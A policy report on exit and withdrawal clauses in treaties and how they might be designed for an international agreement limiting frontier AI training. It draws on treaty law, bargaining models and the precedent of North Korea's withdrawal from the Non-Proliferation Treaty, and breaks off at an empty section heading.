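# Withdrawal and exit rights in the design of an AI agreement

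## What a withdrawal clause does and what the law says without one

A withdrawal clause, or exit clause, lets one party leave a treaty lawfully without the consent of the others. Lawyers also call such a departure a denunciation. These clauses appear in treaties on trade, human rights, arms control and the environment, usually near the end. Some require a departing state only to send a letter, while others require it to give a reason or wait a long time before leaving.

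An international agreement to limit or supervise advanced AI would have to settle the same points. Researchers have published drafts of such an agreement, but as of December 2026 no binding treaty limits frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time). Claims about how an agreement's exit terms would work are therefore based on the drafts, models of how states bargain, and analogies with older treaties.

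Letting states leave a treaty easily makes them easier to recruit but harder to hold. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer gives the fullest account of this trade-off in *Exiting Treaties* (2005). He argues that before a treaty comes into force, the right to leave insures states against a bad bargain, so more will ratify and they may accept deeper commitments. Once the treaty is in force, members may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and partners who expect this have less reason to spend money on complying themselves. Tightening the clause does not simply solve the problem, because some states will then refuse to join, and others will join and cheat once the burden rises. This is all reasoning from incentives, with other things held equal. For AI, the open question is whether an exit right that persuades a state to join would also let it leave just as it came close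 to building what the treaty forbids.

### Leaving a treaty and breaking it

Exit is a lawful, public act. The departing state informs the other parties, needs nobody's approval, and must meet all its treaty obligations until the notice period ends. The notice period is the time between the announcement and the day the departure takes effect. Breach means violating a treaty while still a party to it, and states that do this often try to hide it.

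Suppose a treaty caps the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. A government that secretly permits a larger training run breaches the treaty, but one that gives notice and waits out the notice period before permitting the same run does not. Both have defected, in the sense that they have dropped the agreed restraint to gain an advantage, but the other parties have fewer ways to respond to a state that has left properly. Helfer explains that they cannot bring a case against it before the treaty's own tribunal for its later conduct, apply the treaty's own sanctions to it, or respond by breaking the treaty themselves. They can still deny it any benefits of membership that outsiders do not get anyway, and they can apply pressure from outside the treaty.

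The effect of withdrawal on a state's reputation is harder to predict. Helfer thinks a government that follows the procedure and explains its decision usually loses little, at least if it takes part in many other agreements. Leaving a large package of obligations may hurt its reputation more than breaking one promise would. States can also use exit to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization (ILO) and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, pressed both to change, and later returned.

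Exit is easy to confuse with suspension, which pauses a state's duties without ending its membership, and with joint termination, which ends the treaty for everybody.

| Act | Who decides | Lawful? | What happens to the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit | One state, by notice | Yes, if it meets the treaty's conditions | Continues among the rest; a two-party treaty ends |
| Breach | One state, often in secret | No | Continues, though other parties may gain a right to suspend or end it |
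| Suspension | One state or several, on a ground that the treaty or the law recognizes | Yes | Duties pause |
| Joint termination | All parties | Yes | Ends for all |

The difference between two-party and many-party treaties matters for AI because the United States and China lead the field. If only those two signed, either could end the treaty by leaving. A treaty with forty members would legally remain in force after one left, whether or not it still made sense to the others.

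### The default rules

When a treaty has no rule on some point, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies one. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts at least thirteen articles in the Convention that bear on termination and withdrawal. A state may leave a treaty only on grounds found in the treaty itself or in the Convention.

In ordinary cases, Article 54 allows a party to withdraw either as the treaty provides or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. A state that ignores the treaty's conditions remains a party, and if it stops performing it is probably in breach. Under Article 44, withdrawal applies to the whole treaty unless the parties have agreed otherwise, so by default a member of an AI agreement could not drop the cap on training and keep the rest.

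Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if a treaty has no provision on termination or withdrawal, the presumption is that no party may withdraw. The exceptions are if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

The vague phrase about the "nature" of a treaty leaves a disagreement unresolved. In 1957 Gerald Fitzmaurice, who was preparing the rules for the UN's International Law Commission, presumed that states could not leave a treaty, with exceptions such as alliances and commercial treaties. His successor, Humphrey Waldock, instead listed the kinds of treaty that states could and could not leave. They could leave technical co-operation treaties and the founding charters of international organizations, but not peace, boundary or disarmament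 treaties. The Commission could not agree on the lists, and they were left out of the final text.

An AI agreement without an exit clause would raise that old argument again. A cap on training looks like disarmament, while a shared technical institute looks like co-operation or a founding charter, and a single treaty could easily contain both. Lawyers could therefore argue for or against a state's right to leave.

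Practice has not settled the matter. In 1997 North Korea tried to denounce the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee answered that the omission was deliberate and that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, so a government could not remove them by leaving. The UN Secretary-General also rejected the withdrawal, but on the ground that Article 54 required every other party to consent. Denmark refused in writing, and North Korea resumed filing reports. Scholars also dispute whether Article 56 has become customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the Vienna Convention. The dispute matters for an AI agreement because the United States signed the Convention but never ratified it.

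Article 60 lets parties respond to another party's "material" breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured side may then suspend or terminate the treaty. In a larger one, the other parties may do so only by unanimous agreement. A single state can at most suspend, and only if the breach specially affects it or the treaty is of a kind in which one party's material breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually cite disarmament treaties as the example of that kind, and a compute limit would probably qualify. So if one member cheated, another could lawfully resume training, but it would still be a member and would have to make the case that the cheating had happened.

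The last ground, in Article 62, is a fundamental change of circumstances. A state might invoke it when new technology has changed its situation, but the conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties still to be performed. A state also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument from Hungary in 1997, in a dispute with Slovakia over dams on the Danube.

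*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that the test might be met if a state outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. But the test also requires that the change was not foreseen. Drafters already discuss this event, and the more they discuss it, the harder it becomes for a member to argue later that it was unforeseen. Rapid progress in AI would be an even weaker argument, because it is the reason for having the agreement.

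If drafters leave out the exit clause, the default is therefore that a state which merely changes its mind must stay. Helfer points out that some states leave anyway when the pressure is strong enough.

### Six kinds of exit clause

Helfer sorts exit provisions into six types, drawing on handbooks that the United Nations and other bodies publish for treaty drafters. Treaties often combine these types.

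1. *Exit at any time.* Under the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), any party may denounce whenever it likes, without giving a reason.
2. *No exit for a fixed number of years.* The Paris Agreement on climate change barred notice during its first three years. This report calls such a stretch a waiting period.
3. *Exit only at fixed intervals.* ILO conventions commonly open a one-year window after ten years, and then another after each further ten.
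4. *Exit only on a particular occasion, which may be a date or an event.* The closest arms control example is the extraordinary-events clause, as in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It allowed exit when a party decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The fit is loose, since the departing state alone judged whether such events had occurred.
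5. *Automatic exit on joining a later treaty.* Under standard ILO wording, a state that ratifies a revised convention thereby denounces the old one, once the new one is in force.
6. *Silence.* The Covenant that North Korea tried to leave is the best-known case, and Article 56 governs it.

The most common clause requires advance notice, usually of six or twelve months, sometimes after a waiting period. Most clauses do not require reasons, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. The main exception is arms control, where a withdrawing party must explain its reasons to the other parties, but no judge reviews them.

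Security agreements, the field closest to an AI agreement, lack exit clauses more often than one might expect. Helfer cites a 2010 study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau of 142 randomly chosen agreements, in which 60 per cent had an exit clause but more than half of the security agreements had none. Most of the sample were two-party treaties, so the figures may not apply to a treaty with many parties. Helfer himself counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, which came from only 191 of 5,416 treaties, about 3.5 per cent. States leave treaties regularly, but the withdrawals are concentrated in a small share of treaties that turned out badly.

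### Leaving the organization

A state's membership in a treaty may be separate from its membership in the organization that administers it. Where the treaty is the organization's founding charter, one act ends both. Indonesia left the United Nations this way in 1965, as the Soviet Union and eight allies had left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. Neither charter had an exit clause. All of these states returned within a few years, accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation, and paid part of the dues they had missed. Helfer reads the episodes as a sign that barring withdrawal may not be the best way to keep states co-operating.

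The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets limits on nuclear weapons, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, carries out inspections under separate agreements with each state. North Korea left the agency in 1994, nearly nine years before it announced its final withdrawal from the treaty, and the agency held that the inspection agreement remained in force. Designers of an AI agreement would have to choose between separating limits from inspections in this way and creating both in one text, in which case a state could leave both with a single letter.

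### What exists for AI

No AI agreement now in place tests these rules. The most prominent American instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the accord is one page long and calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. The signatories are companies, so the Vienna Convention does not apply to them. The question of lawful exit hardly arises, because a company can stop following the accord and accept whatever political consequences follow.

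There is even less between governments. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but no agreed text has appeared showing what the guardrails are or how either side could withdraw from them.

The Council of Europe's AI convention lets a party leave by giving notice. A denunciation takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice that arrives on 10 January ends membership on 1 May. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Even in force, it would not restrain frontier AI development. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, excludes national defence, does not oblige parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research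 on systems not yet released. Easy exit does little harm in a treaty like this, because a state gains no military or technical lead by leaving.

Treaties that would restrain frontier AI exist only as proposals, and this report returns often to two of them. The first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at every cognitive task, as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full fifteen-article treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues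 write that many near-frontier models of 2025 already slightly exceeded the higher threshold. Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which MIRI's *Summary* prices at roughly $500,000, would have to move into monitored facilities. The agreement would also restrict some research, create its own inspecting body, and authorize sanctions or, as a last resort, force against anyone trying to build superintelligence. Its exit clause borrows the extraordinary-events wording of arms control treaties and adds a duty to give up the relevant chips before leaving.

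Finke's paper asks how such an agreement would end. It adopts the compute limit and assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, while some states with much weaker but not negligible AI capability have stayed out. It also assumes, as the pessimistic case, that members have no technical means of switching off each other's AI development, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances so that members can respond if one of the outside states catches up. If there were no such states, the paper would recommend having no withdrawal clause.

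## How the right to leave affects which states join

Finke defends an exit clause as protection against rivals outside the agreement. An older argument for such clauses is that governments sign more readily when they know they can leave. If this is right, a strict exit clause would keep some states out of an AI agreement, and companies could train models there that members have forbidden. Political scientists have built the argument into formal models and checked parts of it against hundreds of treaties. They have much better evidence on why drafters write exit clauses than on whether the clauses lead more states to join.

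### Exit as insurance

Helfer argues that the right to leave a treaty works as insurance, because a government cannot know when it ratifies how burdensome compliance will be in ten years. The right has value even if no state ever uses it. Helfer accepts that the prospect of losing influence and damaging their reputation keeps many states in, but a lawful exit is still useful when staying would be worse than those losses.

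The right to leave protects the member that holds it but makes the agreement less reliable for the others. Helfer cites the lawyer Edward Swaine, who argues that parties free to leave at any time will "under-invest in reliance", meaning that they will depend on the arrangement less than they sensibly could. In an AI agreement, such a member might keep spare chips, hold its research teams together and delay moving its computing clusters into monitored facilities. These precautions would give the other members a reason to take their own.

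A state deciding whether to join cares how easily it could leave and how easily the others could. For environmental treaties, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) points out that a long notice requirement protects members against sudden opportunism by their partners. A strict withdrawal clause might then attract a cautious government that a loose one would put off.

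Exit terms also affect what kind of state joins. Helfer expects a strict withdrawal clause to deter governments that are not serious about complying, and a permissive one to let members leave later if they would otherwise keep breaking the rules. Some scholars he cites argue that a treaty achieves deeper cooperation if committed states start it and admit less committed ones over time. This approach is hard to apply to frontier AI, because a founding group that lacked either the United States or China would leave out one of the two states that matter most.

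Helfer offers no formula for how strict exit rules should be. Few treaties outside trade can fine a member for leaving, so he thinks the rules have to rely on reputation, the loss of membership benefits and pressure from outside the treaty. The best degree of strictness also varies with the number of parties, their relative power and the problem they are trying to solve.

### Temporary escape instead of exit

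Trade agreements usually contain an escape clause, a milder option than withdrawal that lets a country temporarily suspend a promise without breaking or leaving the treaty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model when governments would want one.

In their model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the escape clause. They then set trade barriers over many rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating although both do better if neither cheats. In every round, an unpredictable shock changes how hard domestic firms press for protection. Without the clause, a government under heavy pressure breaks the agreement, its partner retaliates, and co-operation may collapse. With the clause, the government raises its barriers, pays the penalty and returns to the agreement in the next round. The partner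 tolerates this because it may need the same relief later.

If the penalty for using an escape clause is too high, governments abandon the whole agreement when a severe shock arrives. If it is too low, they use the clause so often that the treaty restrains them very little. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the predecessor of the World Trade Organization, a country that used the agreement's escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner show that two countries would settle on a moderate penalty, and that co-operation then lasts longer. They also argue that the clause makes the first agreement easier to reach, because governments fight less over a division of gains that they can later adjust.

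An escape clause suits trade because the harm is reversible, since a country can remove a tariff next year. A state that suspended a compute limit for six months to train a forbidden model would still have the model when it came back, and it is hard to see how it could fully compensate the others. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT) agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union had no escape clause. An AI agreement might use one for lesser duties, such as reporting deadlines or contributions to the budget, but for the central restriction a state's choice is to stay bound or leave.

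### Why weak states ask for a way out

The insurance Helfer describes covers bad luck of any kind. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans 2024) concentrates on a narrower danger, that stronger members will change the rules after everyone has joined. The model, which Daßler and colleagues solve in a working paper, has two players. The core is the state or group that can push decisions through. The weak bloc is the members who expect to lose votes, either because they have little power or because their preferences are unusual. A materially strong country can belong to the weak bloc if most members disagree with it.

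The game runs in four steps:

1. The core proposes founding rules, which may give the weak members a veto, a free right to exit, or neither.
2. The weak members join or stay out. If they stay out, no organization forms and everybody gets zero.
3. Once the organization exists, the core proposes a policy that moves an amount *x* from the weak members to itself.
4. The weak members accept the policy, block it if they have a veto, or leave.

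Four more quantities determine the outcome. The original policies are worth θ_C to the core and θ_W to the weak. The weak would lose *w*, through disruption and damage to their reputation, by leaving without a legal right. A state that leaves gains γ (gamma) by dropping the common restraint while the others remain bound, and the others lose the same amount.

Suppose first that weak states have neither a veto nor an exit right. They get θ_W − *x* if they accept the policy and γ − *w* if they leave anyway, so the core raises *x* until the two payoffs are equal, at *x* = θ_W + *w* − γ. When leaving costs more than it gains, weak states end up worse off than if they had never joined. They can foresee this, so they stay out.

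A free exit right removes *w* from the calculation. Leaving is then worth γ, so the core can take at most *x* = θ_W − γ. A veto reduces *x* to zero. The table shows the results for illustrative values of θ_C = 10, θ_W = 4, *w* = 3 and γ = 1.

| Founding rules | Amount the core takes (*x*) | Weak members end with | Core ends with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither veto nor exit right | 6 | −2 | 16 |
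| Free exit right | 3 | 1 | 13 |
| Veto | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The core of strong members would prefer 16, but nobody would join on those terms. Of the terms that weak members would accept, the exit right is the best for the core. Weak members would prefer the veto, and would get it if they wrote the charter. The exit right secures their participation while conceding less to them than the veto would. It ensures that they do no worse than they would outside the agreement, but it gives them little of the gains.

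No state leaves in this example, because the core avoids pushing weak states that far. Daßler and colleagues warn against concluding that an exit clause had no effect just because nobody used it.

The outcome changes if γ is large. If γ rises from 1 to 5 in the example, a weak member with a free exit right leaves even if the core takes nothing, because leaving is worth 5 and staying is worth at most 4. A core that expected this would refuse to grant the right. The weak might still join without it, because the option of leaving unlawfully (now worth 5 − 3 = 2) would still restrain the core. In an AI agreement, γ would be the advantage of training powerful models while everyone else holds back, and it would differ enormously between states with a frontier industry and states without one.

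The model is highly simplified. It assumes that both blocs know all the values in advance, that no outside shocks occur, and that each bloc acts as a unit. Daßler and colleagues acknowledge that shocks could make even the core want an exit clause.

### What the founding charters contain

If the theory is right, exit clauses should be more common in organizations that can outvote a member. The working paper tests this on 264 organizations dating from 1945 to 2014. Exit clauses appear in 39 of the 94 organizations that decide unanimously (41 per cent), in 57 per cent of those where each state has one vote and a majority decides, and in 77 per cent of those where votes are weighted, usually in favour of powerful states. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, a summary of the published version, gives the same three percentages.

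The gap remains after the working paper adjusts for the founders' differences in power, their disagreement in UN votes, and the organization's size, subject and enforcement powers. The predicted chance of an exit clause is then almost 70 per cent under majority or weighted voting and about 40 per cent under unanimity. This estimate uses only 171 organizations, because data on the founders are missing for the rest. Exit clauses were also more common where the founders differed more in material power. The published article reports that vetoes and exit rights substitute for each other.

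Some negotiating histories fit the same account. In 1944 the Western powers designed the International Monetary Fund (IMF) with weighted votes that favoured themselves, but they needed smaller countries to take part and gave them an exit clause. An adviser to the US State Department wrote at the time that the right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the states with the most votes. Poland used the clause in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965. After the European Union had dropped most national vetoes, eastern European countries preparing to join obtained a right to leave.

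In the working paper's estimates, security organizations are also more likely to have an exit clause than organizations outside its named subject areas. Much of the earlier research, including Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010), covered international agreements in general, while Daßler and colleagues studied only organizations, which keep making new rules after states join. An AI agreement with its own governing body would be an organization of this kind.

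### Who gets locked in

How strict an exit clause is may depend on the other party to the treaty. Huikuri and Shim (2024) examined the exit terms of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties in *Never Let Me Go*, later published as *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability*. In these treaties, two countries promise to protect each other's investors, who can usually sue the host government if it breaks the promise.

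Huikuri and Shim measure how long a state would remain bound if it decided to leave the day after ratifying. They add up the lengths of any initial term, the notice period and any sunset clause, which keeps protecting existing investments after the treaty ends. The totals run from half a year to 51 years. Only 3 per cent of the treaties allow exit at any time, and 49 per cent allow it at any time after an initial term. Another 35 per cent allow exit only during a limited window, and a government that misses the window stays bound for a further term.

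The capital exporter, the country whose firms do most of the investing, usually has more bargaining power. Huikuri and Shim argue that a democratic exporter wants to bind its partner, but the same clause also binds the exporter, whose future governments may want to regulate foreign firms. They expect it to accept a long commitment when the partner is an autocracy, whose promises to investors are less credible, and to prefer an easy exit when the partner is another democracy. They expect autocratic exporters to have no strong preference, because these face less pressure from voters and prefer to settle disputes directly with other governments.

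The data support both expectations. The estimates imply that the most democratic exporters commit for two to three years longer with a fully autocratic partner than with a fully democratic one. Autocratic exporters show no detectable difference. The effect is modest compared with a range of 51 years. Huikuri and Shim also treat the country with the larger economy as the exporter, which is a rough way to identify it.

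By analogy, American negotiators would want a long lock-in for China. But the analogy is weakest on the burden each side would bear. The capital exporter in an investment treaty seldom faces the lawsuits, so it gives up little by accepting a strict clause, whereas a compute limit would restrict American companies at least as much as Chinese ones. Chinese negotiators would have their own doubts about whether the United States would stay in the agreement. Helfer reports the conventional view that a US president may withdraw from a treaty without congressional approval, provided that the withdrawal is valid under international law.

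Koremenos and Nau explain strict withdrawal clauses by the type of problem a treaty has to solve. According to Huikuri and Shim's summary, they argue that agreements are more likely to have a long waiting period before withdrawal when they face a commitment problem, where a state's promise may stop suiting it later. An early departure by one state would reduce the treaty's value to those that stay. A limit on AI training would have a severe commitment problem, which is a reason for a strict clause even though the insurance argument favours a loose one.

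### How often states leave, and what they gain by threatening to

States routinely withdraw from treaties, but far less often than they join them. Helfer (2005) counted about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications of multilateral treaties since 1945, and from 1975 onwards a state left some treaty about every ten days. Older treaties lose more members. Of the 265 treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14 per cent had lost at least one member by 2004, and Helfer wonders whether treaties have an average shelf life. Many of these withdrawals were housekeeping, such as leaving obsolete labour conventions.

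States leave organizations more rarely. Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization* describes a dataset of 534 organizations and 198 countries with 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, fewer than five a year. The rate did not rise in the last ten to fifteen years of the data. The data end before President Trump's more recent decision to withdraw the United States from the World Health Organization.

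None of these counts includes threats to withdraw, which may have more effect than actual withdrawals. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that dissatisfied members of an organization can leave or complain, and that being able to leave may make their complaints more effective. Helfer interprets the American withdrawals from the International Labour Organization and UNESCO this way. Both organizations lost American funding, and the United States rejoined UNESCO only in 2003, nineteen years after leaving, once the organization had addressed American complaints.

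An outright threat to leave can work faster. The United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention on air travel, obtained the changes it wanted to the rules on airline liability, and cancelled the notice before it took effect. Helfer's database omits cancelled notices, and therefore some of the most successful uses of exit. At the end of the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Communities withdrew from the old GATT and joined the new World Trade Organization, which forced developing countries to accept a package of obligations they would not otherwise have chosen.

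States with large budgets or markets made all of these threats. Huikuri suggests in *Terminating to Renegotiate?* that weaker states can use exit too. A powerful state can often demand new terms, while a weaker one may have to end the treaty to get its partner to renegotiate. India ended 75 of its investment treaties between 1995 and 2021 and accounts for more than two fifths of all one-sided terminations in that period. But leaving gives a state leverage only if the others want it back. The IMF's founders cared about losing small countries because they needed wide participation to keep the financial system stable.

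A state that carries out its threat to leave a treaty gives up the influence it was trying to increase, because it can no longer send delegates to the treaty's meetings or place its nationals on the treaty's bodies. Averell Schmidt, using a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, finds that the other members also later ratify fewer agreements with the state that left.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) find that international organizations usually survive withdrawals, although the departure of founding members can hasten their end. Survival seems to become more likely when economically powerful states leave, often because the organization reforms or the state returns. The United States and China would be both founders and economic powers in an AI body, so the two findings suggest opposite effects if either left. An organization can also formally exist for years after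 its main rule has stopped constraining its members.

### Whether exit rights have raised membership

Almost all of this evidence concerns the terms states wrote into treaties or what happened when a state left. Testing Helfer's claim would require comparing how many states join similar treaties with and without an exit right, which is hard to do.

Daßler and colleagues say that their hypothesis is not causal, because founders choose voting rules and exit rules together. Their sample also includes only organizations that were founded, so it would miss any negotiation that collapsed because small states could not get an exit clause. Huikuri and Shim correct statistically for which pairs of countries sign investment treaties at all, but they study how strict the signed treaties are. Simply counting members would also mislead, because drafters may offer easy exit where they expect states to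 be reluctant to join. Treaties with generous exit terms could then have few members even if the terms had helped attract members.

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, observed that scholars had often claimed, with little evidence, that flexible terms make states more willing to form agreements and make deeper concessions, especially in trade. They studied the temporary suspension of promises, so even firm results for trade would not show what a right to leave altogether does. In 2020, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* still found that little was known about the link between withdrawal terms and participation in environmental treaties.

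The best support for the insurance argument is therefore how negotiators have behaved. Small states in 1944 and the EU's eastern candidates after the Cold War wanted a right to leave, and stronger states thought it worth granting. So exit rights probably matter to some governments in some negotiations, but this evidence does not show how many more states would join an AI agreement because of them.

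### An AI body led by the United States and China

In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, the United States and China lead a coalition. The other members would resemble the weak bloc in the model. They might fear that the two leaders would later lower the compute threshold for everyone else, divide approvals for large training runs between themselves, or use inspections to learn about foreign industries. Each would be a transfer *x* from weak members to the core, and under the model these members would ask for a veto or an exit right before joining.

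A veto for every member would work poorly because the body would have to update its technical limits often, as developers learn to get more capability from the same computation, and any one of forty governments could block an update. The remaining option is an exit right. The leaders would also lose little from it at first, because a country with no advanced AI industry has almost nothing to gain by dropping the restraint (its γ is close to zero).

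The United States and China are not a single core. Each could be outvoted by the other and its friends, so each would probably insist on its own veto. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Kruck argue more generally, in *Limiting liberal intrusion to save inclusion in the Liberal International Order*, that states vital to solving global problems should have more power to avoid outcomes they oppose. An AI agreement could then give the two leaders vetoes and reserve free exit for the other members. A veto would protect the leaders against hostile decisions, but it would not reduce the gain from leaving and building what the others may not, and that gain is largest for these two states. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* suggests special penalties for powerful members that withdraw, which would suit this case if they could be enforced.

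The model also assumes that a state loses the organization's benefits when it leaves. This is true of IMF loans, but much less true of safety from dangerous AI. If the remaining members keep restraining themselves, the state that left is nearly as safe as before and no longer pays for inspections. Daßler and colleagues accept that exit clauses undermine co-operation when it produces a public good, meaning something that outsiders also enjoy. An AI body would need benefits that it could withhold, such as access to advanced chips or the most capable approved models. Without them, even a harmless member would have little reason to stay, and its departure might encourage others to leave.

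A narrower exit right could address the weak members' main worry. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, an ordinary withdrawal takes a year, but a state that loses a vote on certain amendments may leave at once. An AI agreement could similarly offer quick exit to members that the leaders outvote, while keeping slow and demanding terms for everyone else. This would protect members against changes to the bargain, which is the danger in the model, without helping a state that simply wanted to start training.

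A right to leave meant for harmless members would be granted based on each member's position on the day it signed. A country with no frontier AI industry in 2027 might have one in 2032, perhaps with the help of rented computing power or stolen model weights. The clause would therefore need a test for when a member had stopped being harmless, and a government that failed the test would have strong reason to dispute the result.

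## North Korea and the withdrawal clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea became more dangerous after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and forbids all its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea joined as a non-nuclear state in 1985, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a nuclear device in 2006. No other state has left. Scher and colleagues took the exit wording in their draft AI treaty from arms control agreements like the NPT, so North Korea is the obvious precedent, though an imperfect one.

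### What Article X requires

The first paragraph of Article X of the NPT gives every party, "in exercising its national sovereignty", the right to withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The withdrawing state must give all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of those events. Finke's paper mistakenly gives the notice period as six months, which is the period in the ABM Treaty.

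As under the ABM Treaty, the departing state judges the events for itself. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that whether its allegations are true is therefore not the legal question. The only real limit on the grounds for withdrawal is that the events must relate to the treaty's subject matter. A government could hardly cite a trade dispute, but it could cite a rival's nuclear posture or an unwelcome inspection. In an AI agreement this limit would exclude even less, since almost any new model, chip plant or data centre abroad would relate to the agreement's subject.

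Lawyers disagree about whether a duty of good faith limits the right to withdraw. Kirgis writes that customary international law "arguably" obliges a state to decide in good faith, which would bar it from citing events that its government does not regard as a threat. But the NPT creates no body to examine whether a state acted in good faith, and a pretext is hard to prove when only the government knows what it fears.

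In *NPT Withdrawal*, the lawyers Bunn and Rhinelander argue from the negotiating history that the right to leave the treaty was never absolute. George Bunn helped negotiate the NPT for the United States. In 1967 the American and Soviet negotiators copied most of the withdrawal clause from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which obliged a departing state only to notify the other parties. They added requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons. Brazil objected that these additions restricted the right to leave. The Soviet representative agreed that they did, but justified them by the Council's primary responsibility for peace and security. The United States accepted this explanation and the wording stayed. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the drafters meant the Council to examine every withdrawal, and that the Council may delay, forbid or set conditions on any withdrawal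 that threatens the peace.

This history is good evidence of why the drafters wanted a notice requirement, but weaker evidence that Article X itself limits the right to withdraw, because the Council's power comes from the UN Charter. The Council could act against a threat to the peace even if the NPT had no exit clause, and Bunn and Rhinelander note that it can still act after the three months have run out. The clause gives the Council early warning and a written case to examine, but any action depends on its fifteen members, five of which hold a veto. In an AI agreement with the same arrangement, the United States and China could each veto a resolution about its own departure.

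### The first notice and the Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the treaty reluctantly, because the Soviet Union made membership a condition of nuclear research assistance (du Preez and Potter, *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*, 2003). It did not conclude the required safeguards agreement with the IAEA until 1992. The agency soon found discrepancies in the data North Korea supplied, and in February 1993 it demanded special inspections at the Yongbyon nuclear complex of two plutonium storage sites that North Korea had not opened to inspectors.

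North Korea responded to the inspection demand in March 1993 by giving notice of withdrawal from the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) list the two reasons it gave: a joint American and South Korean military exercise, which it called threatening, and a lack of objectivity among the IAEA's inspectors. It also claimed that the United States had fabricated the intelligence behind the demand. Most members of the Security Council found these reasons inadequate, according to Bunn and Rhinelander. The IAEA referred the case to the Council in April, and four of the five permanent members appeared ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty. China refused, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors, which it did not do.

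Direct talks with the United States achieved more. On 11 June 1993, one day before its notice of withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. North Korea described the suspension as a unilateral moratorium that would last "as long as it deemed necessary". (Du Preez and Potter sometimes give the year as 1994, but North Korea issued and suspended the notice in 1993.) Article X does not provide for suspending a notice. For the next nine years North Korea claimed a "unique status" under the treaty and used this claim to avoid full inspections. The IAEA's governing bodies rejected the claim and held that the safeguards agreement was binding.

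The inspection dispute nearly led to war. The United States was preparing to attack the reactor and the plutonium plant when former president Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in 1994 and reported that Kim was willing to negotiate. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze and eventually dismantle its production of weapons-grade material, remain in the NPT and comply fully with safeguards. The United States promised heavy fuel oil, two light-water reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, steps towards normal relations, and formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

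North Korea's notice of withdrawal never took effect, but it helped the country obtain talks, fuel and a promise of reactors. Helfer's count of withdrawals leaves out cancelled notices like this one. North Korea also had leverage because American negotiators cared about the plutonium at Yongbyon, and the same threat from a country without a reactor would have had no effect.

### One day's notice

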